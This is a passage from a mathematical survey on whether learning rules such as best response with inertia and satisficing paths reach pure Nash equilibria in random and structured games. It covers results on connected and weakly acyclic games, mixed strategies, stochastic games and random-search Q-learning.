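3. *All good profiles can reach one another.* Take any route from one to the other that changes one strategy at a time, ignoring the arrows. Each profile on the way has a good neighbour, and the good neighbours of two successive profiles differ in at most three strategies, so play can hop from one to the next.
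4. *The other profiles attach to this mass.* A profile that is not an equilibrium has an arrow out, and with high probability it can reach more than n/2 profiles, at least one of which is good. An equilibrium wins all its lines, so at least *n* other profiles can reach it, and a good one is very likely to be among those that can.

A path from any non-equilibrium profile to any equilibrium therefore runs through the good profiles.

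The limit on the number of strategies comes from the second step, which must succeed for all pairs of profiles at once. There are up to K^(2n) pairs, so n²/(800K²) has to exceed 2n ln K. With two strategies per player, that requires more than about 4,400 players. The theorem's constants are therefore of little use for games of ordinary size, where the evidence comes from simulations. Johnston and colleagues think the limit may be much stricter than necessary, but their method does not go beyond it.

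The exponential rate cannot improve much, however. The smallest possible trap consists of two players who play matching pennies while everyone else is satisfied at all four profiles. If each player has two strategies, the average number of such traps in a random game is

n(n − 1)/2 × 2^(3−3n)

With ten players, there is about one trap per 3 million games. With four or more players, the rest of the game can also contain a pure equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues use this to show that, for a fixed number of strategies, the share of games that are not weakly acyclic under best response falls no faster than exponentially as the number of players grows.

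Johnston and colleagues also define super-connected games, in which every profile that is not an equilibrium can reach every profile with an incoming arrow. Nearly all games with many players are super-connected if each player has two or three strategies, but nearly none are if each has four or more.

The obstacle is a profile that wins only one line, whose other profiles on that line have no arrows in at all. Only those few profiles can ever reach it. The average number of such profiles in a game is

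n × ((k − 1)^k / k^(k−1))^(n−1)

The base of the power is 1/2 for two strategies, 8/9 for three and 81/64 for four, so the number shrinks with *n* for two or three strategies and grows for four. For three strategies it shrinks slowly, from about 3.5 with ten players to about 1 with thirty. Accordingly, almost no three-strategy games in the simulations were super-connected, and Johnston and colleagues expect the theorem's effect to become visible only above about thirty players.

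### Three or more players with many strategies

Games with many strategies are common, since a strategy may be a bid in an auction or an argument in a debate between AI models. In most profiles of such games (99.7% with three players and 1,000 strategies each), no player is playing a best response, so the argument about profiles with many arrows in and out fails.

Johnston and colleagues' 2026 paper instead works backwards from an equilibrium. The equilibrium is the best response on all *n* lines through it, so every other profile on those lines can reach it in one best response. Each of these profiles lies on n − 1 further lines and is the best response on each of them with probability 1/k. If it is the best response on one, all profiles on that line can reach the equilibrium too. Each line therefore leads back to about n − 1 new lines on average, and when *k* is large the number of new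 lines approximately follows a Poisson distribution.

The lines multiply like the descendants in a family tree. Let η be the probability that the descendants of one line die out. This happens exactly when the descendants of each of its children die out, so η is the smallest solution of

η = e^((n−1)(η−1))

The *n* families of lines that start at the equilibrium all die out with probability λ = η^n. If they do, only the profiles on a few lines have a path to the equilibrium. Otherwise the lines keep multiplying, and with high probability every non-equilibrium profile has a path to the equilibrium.

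For three players, η ≈ 0.203 and λ ≈ 0.0084, so fewer than 1% of equilibria are hard to reach. On average, each of these can be reached from only about five lines, which contain about 5,000 of the billion profiles when each player has 1,000 strategies.

As *k* grows, the numbers of easy-to-reach and hard-to-reach equilibria in a random game become independent Poisson variables with means 1 − λ and λ. A game with a pure equilibrium is connected exactly when none of its equilibria is hard to reach. For a fixed number of players *n* ≥ 3, the share of such games that are not connected therefore tends to

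ζ_n = (1 − e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−1))

The numerator is the chance that a game has at least one hard-to-reach equilibrium, and the denominator is the chance that it has any pure equilibrium.

The same result also yields the share of games that are not weakly acyclic under best response. This is a derivation from the Poisson limits, and Johnston and colleagues do not state the figure. If a game has an easy-to-reach equilibrium, every profile has a path to it. If all its equilibria are hard to reach, the few lines that lead to them leave nearly all profiles without a path to any. So a game with an equilibrium fails to be weakly acyclic when it has at least one hard-to-reach equilibrium and no easy one. The two counts are independent, which gives

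share not weakly acyclic under best response → e^(−(1−λ)) × ζ_n

| Players | η | λ | Not connected | Not weakly acyclic under best response (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | all | all |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.0084 | 1.32%, or 1 in 76 | 0.49%, or 1 in 204 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.000013 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.000000003 | 1 in 206 million | 1 in 561 million |

The theorem covers three or more players, but the formula is also correct for two. With two players, each line leads back to only one new line on average, and a branching process that averages one offspring eventually dies out. Every equilibrium is therefore hard to reach, which agrees with the earlier finding that almost no large two-player games are weakly acyclic under best response.

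Adding a third player changes this. Of the three-player games with many strategies, no ties and a pure equilibrium, about 98.7% are connected and another 0.8% are weakly acyclic but not connected. Only about 0.5% contain profiles from which best responses can never reach a pure equilibrium, and this share cannot be larger under better responses.

The cycles that can prevent convergence in two-player games also connect different parts of larger games. When the strategies of everyone except players 1 and 2 are fixed, best responses in the remaining two-player game usually lead into a cycle. With probability at least 1/100, the two-player game has a cycle of at least √k profiles that best responses reach from a sizeable share of its profiles. There are k^(n−2) ways to fix the other players' strategies, so such cycles occur throughout the larger game. At almost every profile on such a cycle,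 some other player can gain by changing strategy, which takes play into a different two-player game with its own cycle.

Johnston and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all these cycles can reach one another, every non-equilibrium profile can reach one of them, and each easy-to-reach equilibrium can be reached from one of the cycles. The cycles have the same role as good profiles do in games with many players.

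Together, the two papers show that the share of connected games tends to 1 as the number of players grows, however many strategies each player has. This result covers games where neither the number of players nor the number of strategies is small compared with the other, but it does not keep the exponential rate.

### What is left of the impossibility theorem

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no fixed uncoupled rule with one period of recall converges to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But best response with inertia is such a rule, and it converges in every game that is weakly acyclic under best response. Johnston and colleagues conclude that, when there are enough players relative to strategies, it converges in all but an exponentially small share of the games without ties that have a pure equilibrium.

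With three players and many strategies, the theorem on connected games guarantees that play converges from every starting profile in about 98.7% of games, and the derivation above raises this to about 99.5%. Play may also converge from some starting profiles in the remaining games, so the chance of convergence from a random start can be higher.

The counterexamples to general rules depend on a rare coincidence. In Hart and Mas-Colell's three-player game, play gets stuck because exactly one player is dissatisfied at each profile it visits. A random game with 20 players and two strategies each has, on average, 20 such profiles out of more than a million. Fewer than one in 1,300 of these games has a better-response move from one such profile to another, and a cycle needs at least four such profiles connected in a ring.

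Johnston and colleagues compare this to the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which is very slow on some specially constructed problems but fast on most problems people solve in practice.

The result extends to the other rules that converge in weakly acyclic games. Adaptive play, better replies with sampling, regret with inertia and simple experimentation each keep their guarantees in nearly every game that has many players, a pure equilibrium and no ties.

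### What counts as a typical game

These shares depend on giving every game the same weight, which Johnston and colleagues accept as a limitation. Congestion games are a standard model of traffic, yet they make up almost none of the games counted. Johnston and colleagues defend equal weights by arguing that nobody knows in advance which structures deserve more.

The theorem carries over to any class that makes up a fixed share of all games with a pure equilibrium. For example, about 18% of large games have exactly two pure equilibria, and nearly all of these must be connected, since otherwise the theorem would have too many exceptions. The theorem implies nothing about a class whose share tends to 0, and such a class can still be huge. For example, games with ten players and two strategies each have 2^5120 possible arrow patterns, and a class with 2^5000 patterns would make up less than 1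 in 10^36 of them.

Most games that people write down have some structure that puts them in a class like this, and structure can change the picture completely. Suppose 200 players form 100 separate pairs, and each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and their partner's. Everyone has three strategies. Of the 729 possible best-response patterns for one pair, 573 have a pure equilibrium, and 18 of those also have a best-response cycle between the other two rows and columns. If each pair has a pure equilibrium, so does the whole game, but best responses are sure to reach one only if no pair has such a cycle. The chance of this is

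(555/573)^100 ≈ 4%

About 96% of these games with an equilibrium are not weakly acyclic under best response, even though they have 200 players with only three strategies each. The share rises as more pairs are added. In an unstructured game, a cycle between two players breaks because some of the many other players want to move, and their moves change the two players' payoffs. Here, other players' moves don't affect the pair's payoffs.

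Separate pairs are the extreme case of a graphical game. Johnston and colleagues suggest studying graphical games, anonymous games and action-graph games. In an action-graph game, the payoff of a strategy depends on how many players choose that strategy or certain related ones.

How many of these games are weakly acyclic or connected when the neighbourhoods overlap, or when players are interchangeable, still appears to be open.

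Mimun and colleagues found that a little common interest makes best responses converge in large two-player games. Structure also affects how often a pure equilibrium exists. According to a survey by Karelas and colleagues, the number of pure equilibria in large symmetric games is distributed as 2X + Y, where X and Y are independent Poisson variables with means 1/2 and 1. The chance of none is therefore e^(−3/2), so about 78% of these games have a pure equilibrium, compared with 63% of games with independent payoffs.

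All the theorems on connected games exclude games without a pure equilibrium, which make up about 37% of large games. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *Pure ε-equilibrium in random games*, proved that for any ε > 0, as the number of players grows, almost every game has a profile at which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

If each player has two strategies and payoffs are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, the probability that a given player can gain at most ε by switching from a given profile is 1/2 + ε − ε²/2. The average number of approximate equilibria is therefore (1 + 2ε − ε²)^n. With 20 players and ε = 0.1, that is about 32, compared with an average of one exact equilibrium. However, players who respond to gains smaller than ε will leave any of these profiles that is not an exact equilibrium, so the existence of approximate equilibria does not by itself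 make play settle.

### Speed and ties

The theorems on connected games do not bound how long play takes to reach an equilibrium, and Johnston and colleagues expect best responses with inertia to need exponential time. This is plausible because in a typical connected game play can get from almost any profile to almost any other, so a move towards an equilibrium is easy to undo, and play wanders until it happens to reach one. The rough estimate for random games with two strategies and no ties is that each additional player doubles the number of moves needed.

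The theorems also exclude ties. Games without ties are in one sense the normal case, because small random changes to the payoffs remove all ties, but some games have ties by construction. When players move in turn, two plans give the same payoffs if they differ only at a point that play never reaches. In the small game tree where player 1 chooses L or R and player 2 then chooses l or r, player 2's plans ll and lr are equally good against L. Perturbing the payoffs of such a game gives different payoffs to plans that lead to the same play.

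Ties can also affect whether play settles, as in the three-player game with In and Out, where an indifferent player never makes the move that would let the others settle. Amiet and colleagues allowed for ties when each player has two strategies, and Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong studied the same case in 2024. Johnston and colleagues know of no results on the connectivity of games with ties when players have three or more strategies.

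## 2023–2026: Letting dissatisfied players try any strategy

Most large random games with a pure equilibrium are weakly acyclic, but a particular game may not be. In the 3×3 game where (T, L) gives both players 9, for example, better-response play that enters the opposite corner never leaves it. Bora Yongacoglu, Gürdal Arslan, Serdar Yüksel and their co-authors have studied what happens when a player who is not at a best response may switch to any strategy, even a worse one.

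### Satisficing paths

*Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021; journal version 2023) defines a satisficing path as a sequence of profiles in which every player who is at a best response keeps their strategy. The other players may keep theirs or switch to any strategy, and several may switch at once. The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for a search that stops at a good enough option.

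In later work on pure strategies, Yongacoglu and colleagues call a game generalized weakly acyclic if, from every profile, some satisficing path leads to a pure equilibrium. Every weakly acyclic game qualifies, because an improvement path is also a satisficing path.

Their definition of weak acyclicity allows simultaneous moves and also lets a dissatisfied player switch to an equally good strategy. Under this definition, the three-player game whose only equilibrium is (1, 1, C) is weakly acyclic, although improvements by one player at a time get trapped there. Satisficing paths reach that equilibrium even when only one player moves at a time. From (0, 0, A), player 1 switches to 1. Player 3 then switches to C, the worst of the three options at that point, and player 2 gains by switching to 1.

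### Out of the corner

In the 3×3 game, exactly one player is dissatisfied at each profile of the trap. That player can leave by giving up a payoff of 1:

| Profile in the trap | First move | Mover's payoff | Second move | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (M, C) | column player to L | 1 → 0 | row player to T | 0 → 9 |
| (M, R) | row player to T | 1 → 0 | column player to L | 0 → 9 |
| (B, R) | column player to L | 1 → 0 | row player to T | 0 → 9 |
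| (B, C) | row player to T | 1 → 0 | column player to L | 0 → 9 |

The first move is the only one that is not an improvement. It leaves both players dissatisfied, so the player who has just moved could move again, but on this path that player must wait while the other makes a best response. From each of the four cells outside the trap and the equilibrium, one move reaches the equilibrium. The game is therefore generalized weakly acyclic, although it is not weakly acyclic even with simultaneous moves.

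### An old rule under a new name

To turn these paths into a rule of behaviour, Yongacoglu and colleagues use Hart and Mas-Colell's stay-or-randomize rule from 2006. They prove that a game is generalized weakly acyclic exactly when this rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every starting profile.

The boundary that Jaggard and colleagues drew in 2014 therefore applies to this class too. Every game with unique best responses and a pure equilibrium belongs to the class if it has two players, or has three players and one of them has only two strategies. For larger games, and for most sizes when payoffs can tie, membership depends on the particular game.

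### Two players: one strict preference is enough

Yongacoglu and colleagues first show that a two-player game with a strict pure equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching alone, is always in the class, whatever ties it has elsewhere. Their stronger theorem requires strictness for only one of the two players. The following game shows the difference, with *x* equal to 0 or 1:

| | L | C | R |
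|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **M** | x, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | x, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (T, L). If x = 1, renaming the strategies gives Hart and Mas-Colell's 3×3 game with ties, and no satisficing path reaches (T, L) from any other cell.

If x = 0, T is the row player's only best response to L, and the game belongs to the class. From (M, R), for example, the row player moves to B, the column player moves to L without gaining, and the row player then gains by moving to T. The column player is still indifferent among all three columns against T.

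Let (r, c) be the equilibrium, with *r* the row player's only best response to *c*. If the column player is dissatisfied, the argument for games with unique best responses still works: the column player moves to *c*, and the row player then moves to *r* if not already there. If only the row player is dissatisfied, they move to a row that makes the column player dissatisfied, if one exists, which leads back to the first case. If there is no such row, the column player's strategy is a best response to every row, so play reaches an equilibrium when the row player makes a best response.

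The row player must strictly prefer *r* to every alternative. Yongacoglu and colleagues give a 4×4 game in which the equilibrium strategy is better than one alternative and ties with the other two, and most cells have no satisficing path to the equilibrium.

### Three or more players

With more players, a strict equilibrium does not guarantee that a game is generalized weakly acyclic. Fixing some players, but not all, at their part of a strict equilibrium *e* leaves a smaller game among the others. If every such smaller game has only one pure equilibrium, the whole game is generalized weakly acyclic.

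To see why, consider the players who are not playing their part of *e* in any profile that is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium of the game among these players is their part of *e*. None of them is playing it, so at least one of them is dissatisfied and can switch to their part of *e*. The number of players who play their part of *e* rises with each move, so play stops after at most *n* moves.

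For ten players, this means checking 1,022 smaller games. If each player has two strategies, the condition of Fabrikant and colleagues requires exactly one equilibrium in each of 59,049 subgames. The result here is also weaker than theirs, because the moves on the path need not be improvements when players have more than two strategies.

A more general condition lets the target equilibrium depend on the starting point. Suppose three players each choose *a* or *b*, and everyone receives the size of the largest group making the same choice. At (a, a, b), players 1 and 2 stay because each gets 2 and would still get 2 after switching alone. If the target is (a, a, a), player 3 switches to *a* and play reaches the equilibrium. If the target is (b, b, b), play cannot reach it, because player 3 already plays *b* and nobody else may move.

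In general, the dissatisfied players all switch to their part of the target at once, and each satisfied player holds out until they become dissatisfied. The group of holdouts can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing, and then no holdout wants to move. The game is in the class if, for every starting profile, some target guarantees that the final profile is an equilibrium.

Yongacoglu and colleagues also show that it matters whether the equilibrium is unique once some players' strategies are fixed. They construct a 3×3×3 game that has a strict equilibrium no matter which players' strategies are fixed, but in which some profiles have no satisficing path to the full game's only equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's 3×3×3 game, where (C, C, C) gives everyone 6, has the same property. If player 1 is fixed at C, the other two have equilibria at (C, C), (A, B) and (B, A). The extra equilibria,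 (A, B) and (B, A), keep two players satisfied while the third changes strategy.

### Symmetric games

A game is symmetric if all players have the same available strategies and payoffs do not depend on the players' identities. Two players who use the same strategy then get the same payoff, so they are either both satisfied or both dissatisfied. Every symmetric game with a pure equilibrium is therefore in the class, regardless of the number of players or payoff ties.

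The proof of Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel builds a cohort of players who all use the same strategy, starting with one player and anyone who happens to match. As long as play is not at an equilibrium, the cohort grows:

1. If the cohort is satisfied, somebody outside it is not, and that player copies the cohort's strategy.
2. If the cohort is dissatisfied, all its members copy the strategy of some outsider, who thereby joins.

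Once the cohort includes everyone, either play is at an equilibrium or all players are dissatisfied. In the second case they can all move to an equilibrium at once.

Suppose two players play rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, but may also call a truce. If both call a truce, each gets 9. If only one does, that player gets −2, the lowest payoff in the game, and the other gets 0. Better responses that start among rock, paper and scissors therefore never lead to a truce. On a satisficing path, a dissatisfied player may switch to any strategy. The loser at (rock, paper) can switch to paper, and then both players are dissatisfied because either could win by switching to scissors. Both may then call a truce at the same time.

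### Mixed strategies

The obstacles disappear if players can choose their strategies at random. Each player then has a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each strategy, and is satisfied if it maximizes their expected payoff against the others' mixed strategies. Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* that in every finite game, a satisficing path leads from any mixed profile to a Nash equilibrium in at most *n* moves. Earlier results covered only two-player games and symmetric games.

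The 3×3 game above with x = 1, where pure strategies fail, is an example. At (M, C), the row player gets 1 and must stay, while the column player gets 0 and wants to switch to R. If the column player instead plays C with probability 0.4 and R with probability 0.6, they get 0.6. They would get 1 from R alone, so they are still dissatisfied. The row player now gets 0.4 from M and could get 0.6 from B, so they are dissatisfied too. Both players may therefore move, and the next profile can be (T, L).

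The general proof also makes more players dissatisfied before it satisfies them:

1. While some players are satisfied, look for a change by the dissatisfied players that keeps all of them dissatisfied and upsets at least one more player. Make it and repeat.
2. If everyone becomes dissatisfied, all players move to a Nash equilibrium together.
3. If no such change exists, hold the satisfied players fixed. The game among the others has a Nash equilibrium, and they move to it.

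The third step is difficult because the move could make satisfied players dissatisfied. Call the dissatisfied players the movers, and let *e* be the profile they move to. The movers cannot make anyone else dissatisfied while every mover stays dissatisfied, so it is enough to find profiles arbitrarily close to *e* at which every mover is dissatisfied. The other players are satisfied at those profiles, and therefore also at *e*, because expected payoffs are continuous.

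Let *w* be a profile close to the current one where every mover is still dissatisfied but uses every strategy with positive probability. Suppose one mover were satisfied at infinitely many points before *e* on the straight line from *w* to *e*. The mover uses every strategy at each of these points, so all of that player's strategies would have equal payoffs there. The difference between the payoffs of any two strategies is a polynomial in the position along the line, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is 0 everywhere. The player would then also be satisfied at *w*, which is a contradiction. Each mover is therefore satisfied at only finitely many points before *e*, so every mover is dissatisfied at all points before *e* that are close enough to it.

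This result does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem on smooth uncoupled rules, because the path jumps and choosing it requires knowing everyone's payoffs. The last move goes straight to a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows a fast general method for computing one. The result therefore removes an obstacle to learning rules of this type but does not provide such a rule.

### Games with changing states

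The polynomial argument fails in stochastic games, where decisions also change the situation, because the value of a decision includes future payoffs that depend on the other players' policies in a more complicated way. Yongacoglu and colleagues had solved the two-player and symmetric cases. In 2024 they left the general case with three or more players open, though the only obstacle they saw was their proof technique.

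In *Grouped Satisficing Paths in Pure Strategy Games*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) closed this gap for all stochastic games with finitely many states, players and decisions. They replaced polynomials with analytic functions, which, like polynomials, are 0 everywhere along a line if they are 0 on any stretch of it. From a given start, they followed satisficing paths to a profile with as few satisfied players as possible. They then proved that these players would stay satisfied whatever the others did, so the others can move to an equilibrium among themselves. The result also holds if policies use a fixed number of past rounds.

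Neither proof covers players who stop as soon as they are within some ε > 0 of the best payoff. Approximate equilibria then also count as endpoints, but more players must keep their strategies fixed along the way. Both proofs use exact indifference, which an approximate best response does not imply. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel proved that paths exist for every ε in two-player games and symmetric games. The question is open for other games with three or more players. It is also open whether paths still exist if dissatisfied players can change their mixtures only a little at a time.

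### Learning by random search

Yongacoglu and colleagues adapted decentralized Q-learning, in which players revise their policies only at the end of long learning phases. In their version, a player whose policy is not close enough to the best sometimes picks one completely at random, whereas under the older rule it would pick a near-best one. If the phases are long enough, the earlier guarantees carry over to generalized weakly acyclic games in which the players' strategies are deterministic policies.

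They tested the rule on a game with two players, two states and three decisions, in which better responses can get stuck. Each player has nine policies, and one of the 81 combinations is an equilibrium. The share of runs at the equilibrium rose over 300 phases of 30,000 periods each, nine million periods in total. With ten states, each player would have 59,049 policies, making about 3.5 billion combinations.

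Mixed policies add another problem, because a random draw from a continuum has probability 0 of hitting an exact equilibrium. The 2021 algorithm for symmetric games therefore restricts players to a finite grid of policies. If the grid is fine enough and the same for everyone, it contains an approximate equilibrium and satisficing paths to it, and play reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability. Extending this approach to other games with three or more players requires answering the open question about ε. The grid also grows quickly with the number of states. With three decisions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, it has 66 policies for one state and 4,356 for two.

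Random search can be slow even in easy games. In a game where two players each have 100 strategies and only want to match, best responses with inertia of 1/2 take two periods on average to reach a match after a mismatch. Under stay-or-randomize, both players draw again at random after every mismatch, so reaching a match takes 100 periods on average.

Players can also lose payoff by making moves that are not improvements. In the 3×3 game with the payoff of 9, play that starts in the trap spends nine periods on average in the four outer cells before it reaches the equilibrium. Those cells give a payoff of 0, so each player loses about 13.5 in total compared with staying in the trap, and recovers it in two periods at the equilibrium. With a payoff of −100 in the outer cells, the moves would be the same, but recovering the loss would take about 122 periods.

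If (T, L) gave each player 0.5 instead of 9, it would still be the only pure equilibrium. The rule would then move players from a trap, where better responses would have kept them at an average of 1.5, to an equilibrium where they get 0.5 forever.

*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* suggests a compromise in which players normally improve their payoffs and try worse strategies only when they detect a cycle. This would limit the payoff players lose by experimenting, but the paper does not test such a rule or prove that it converges.
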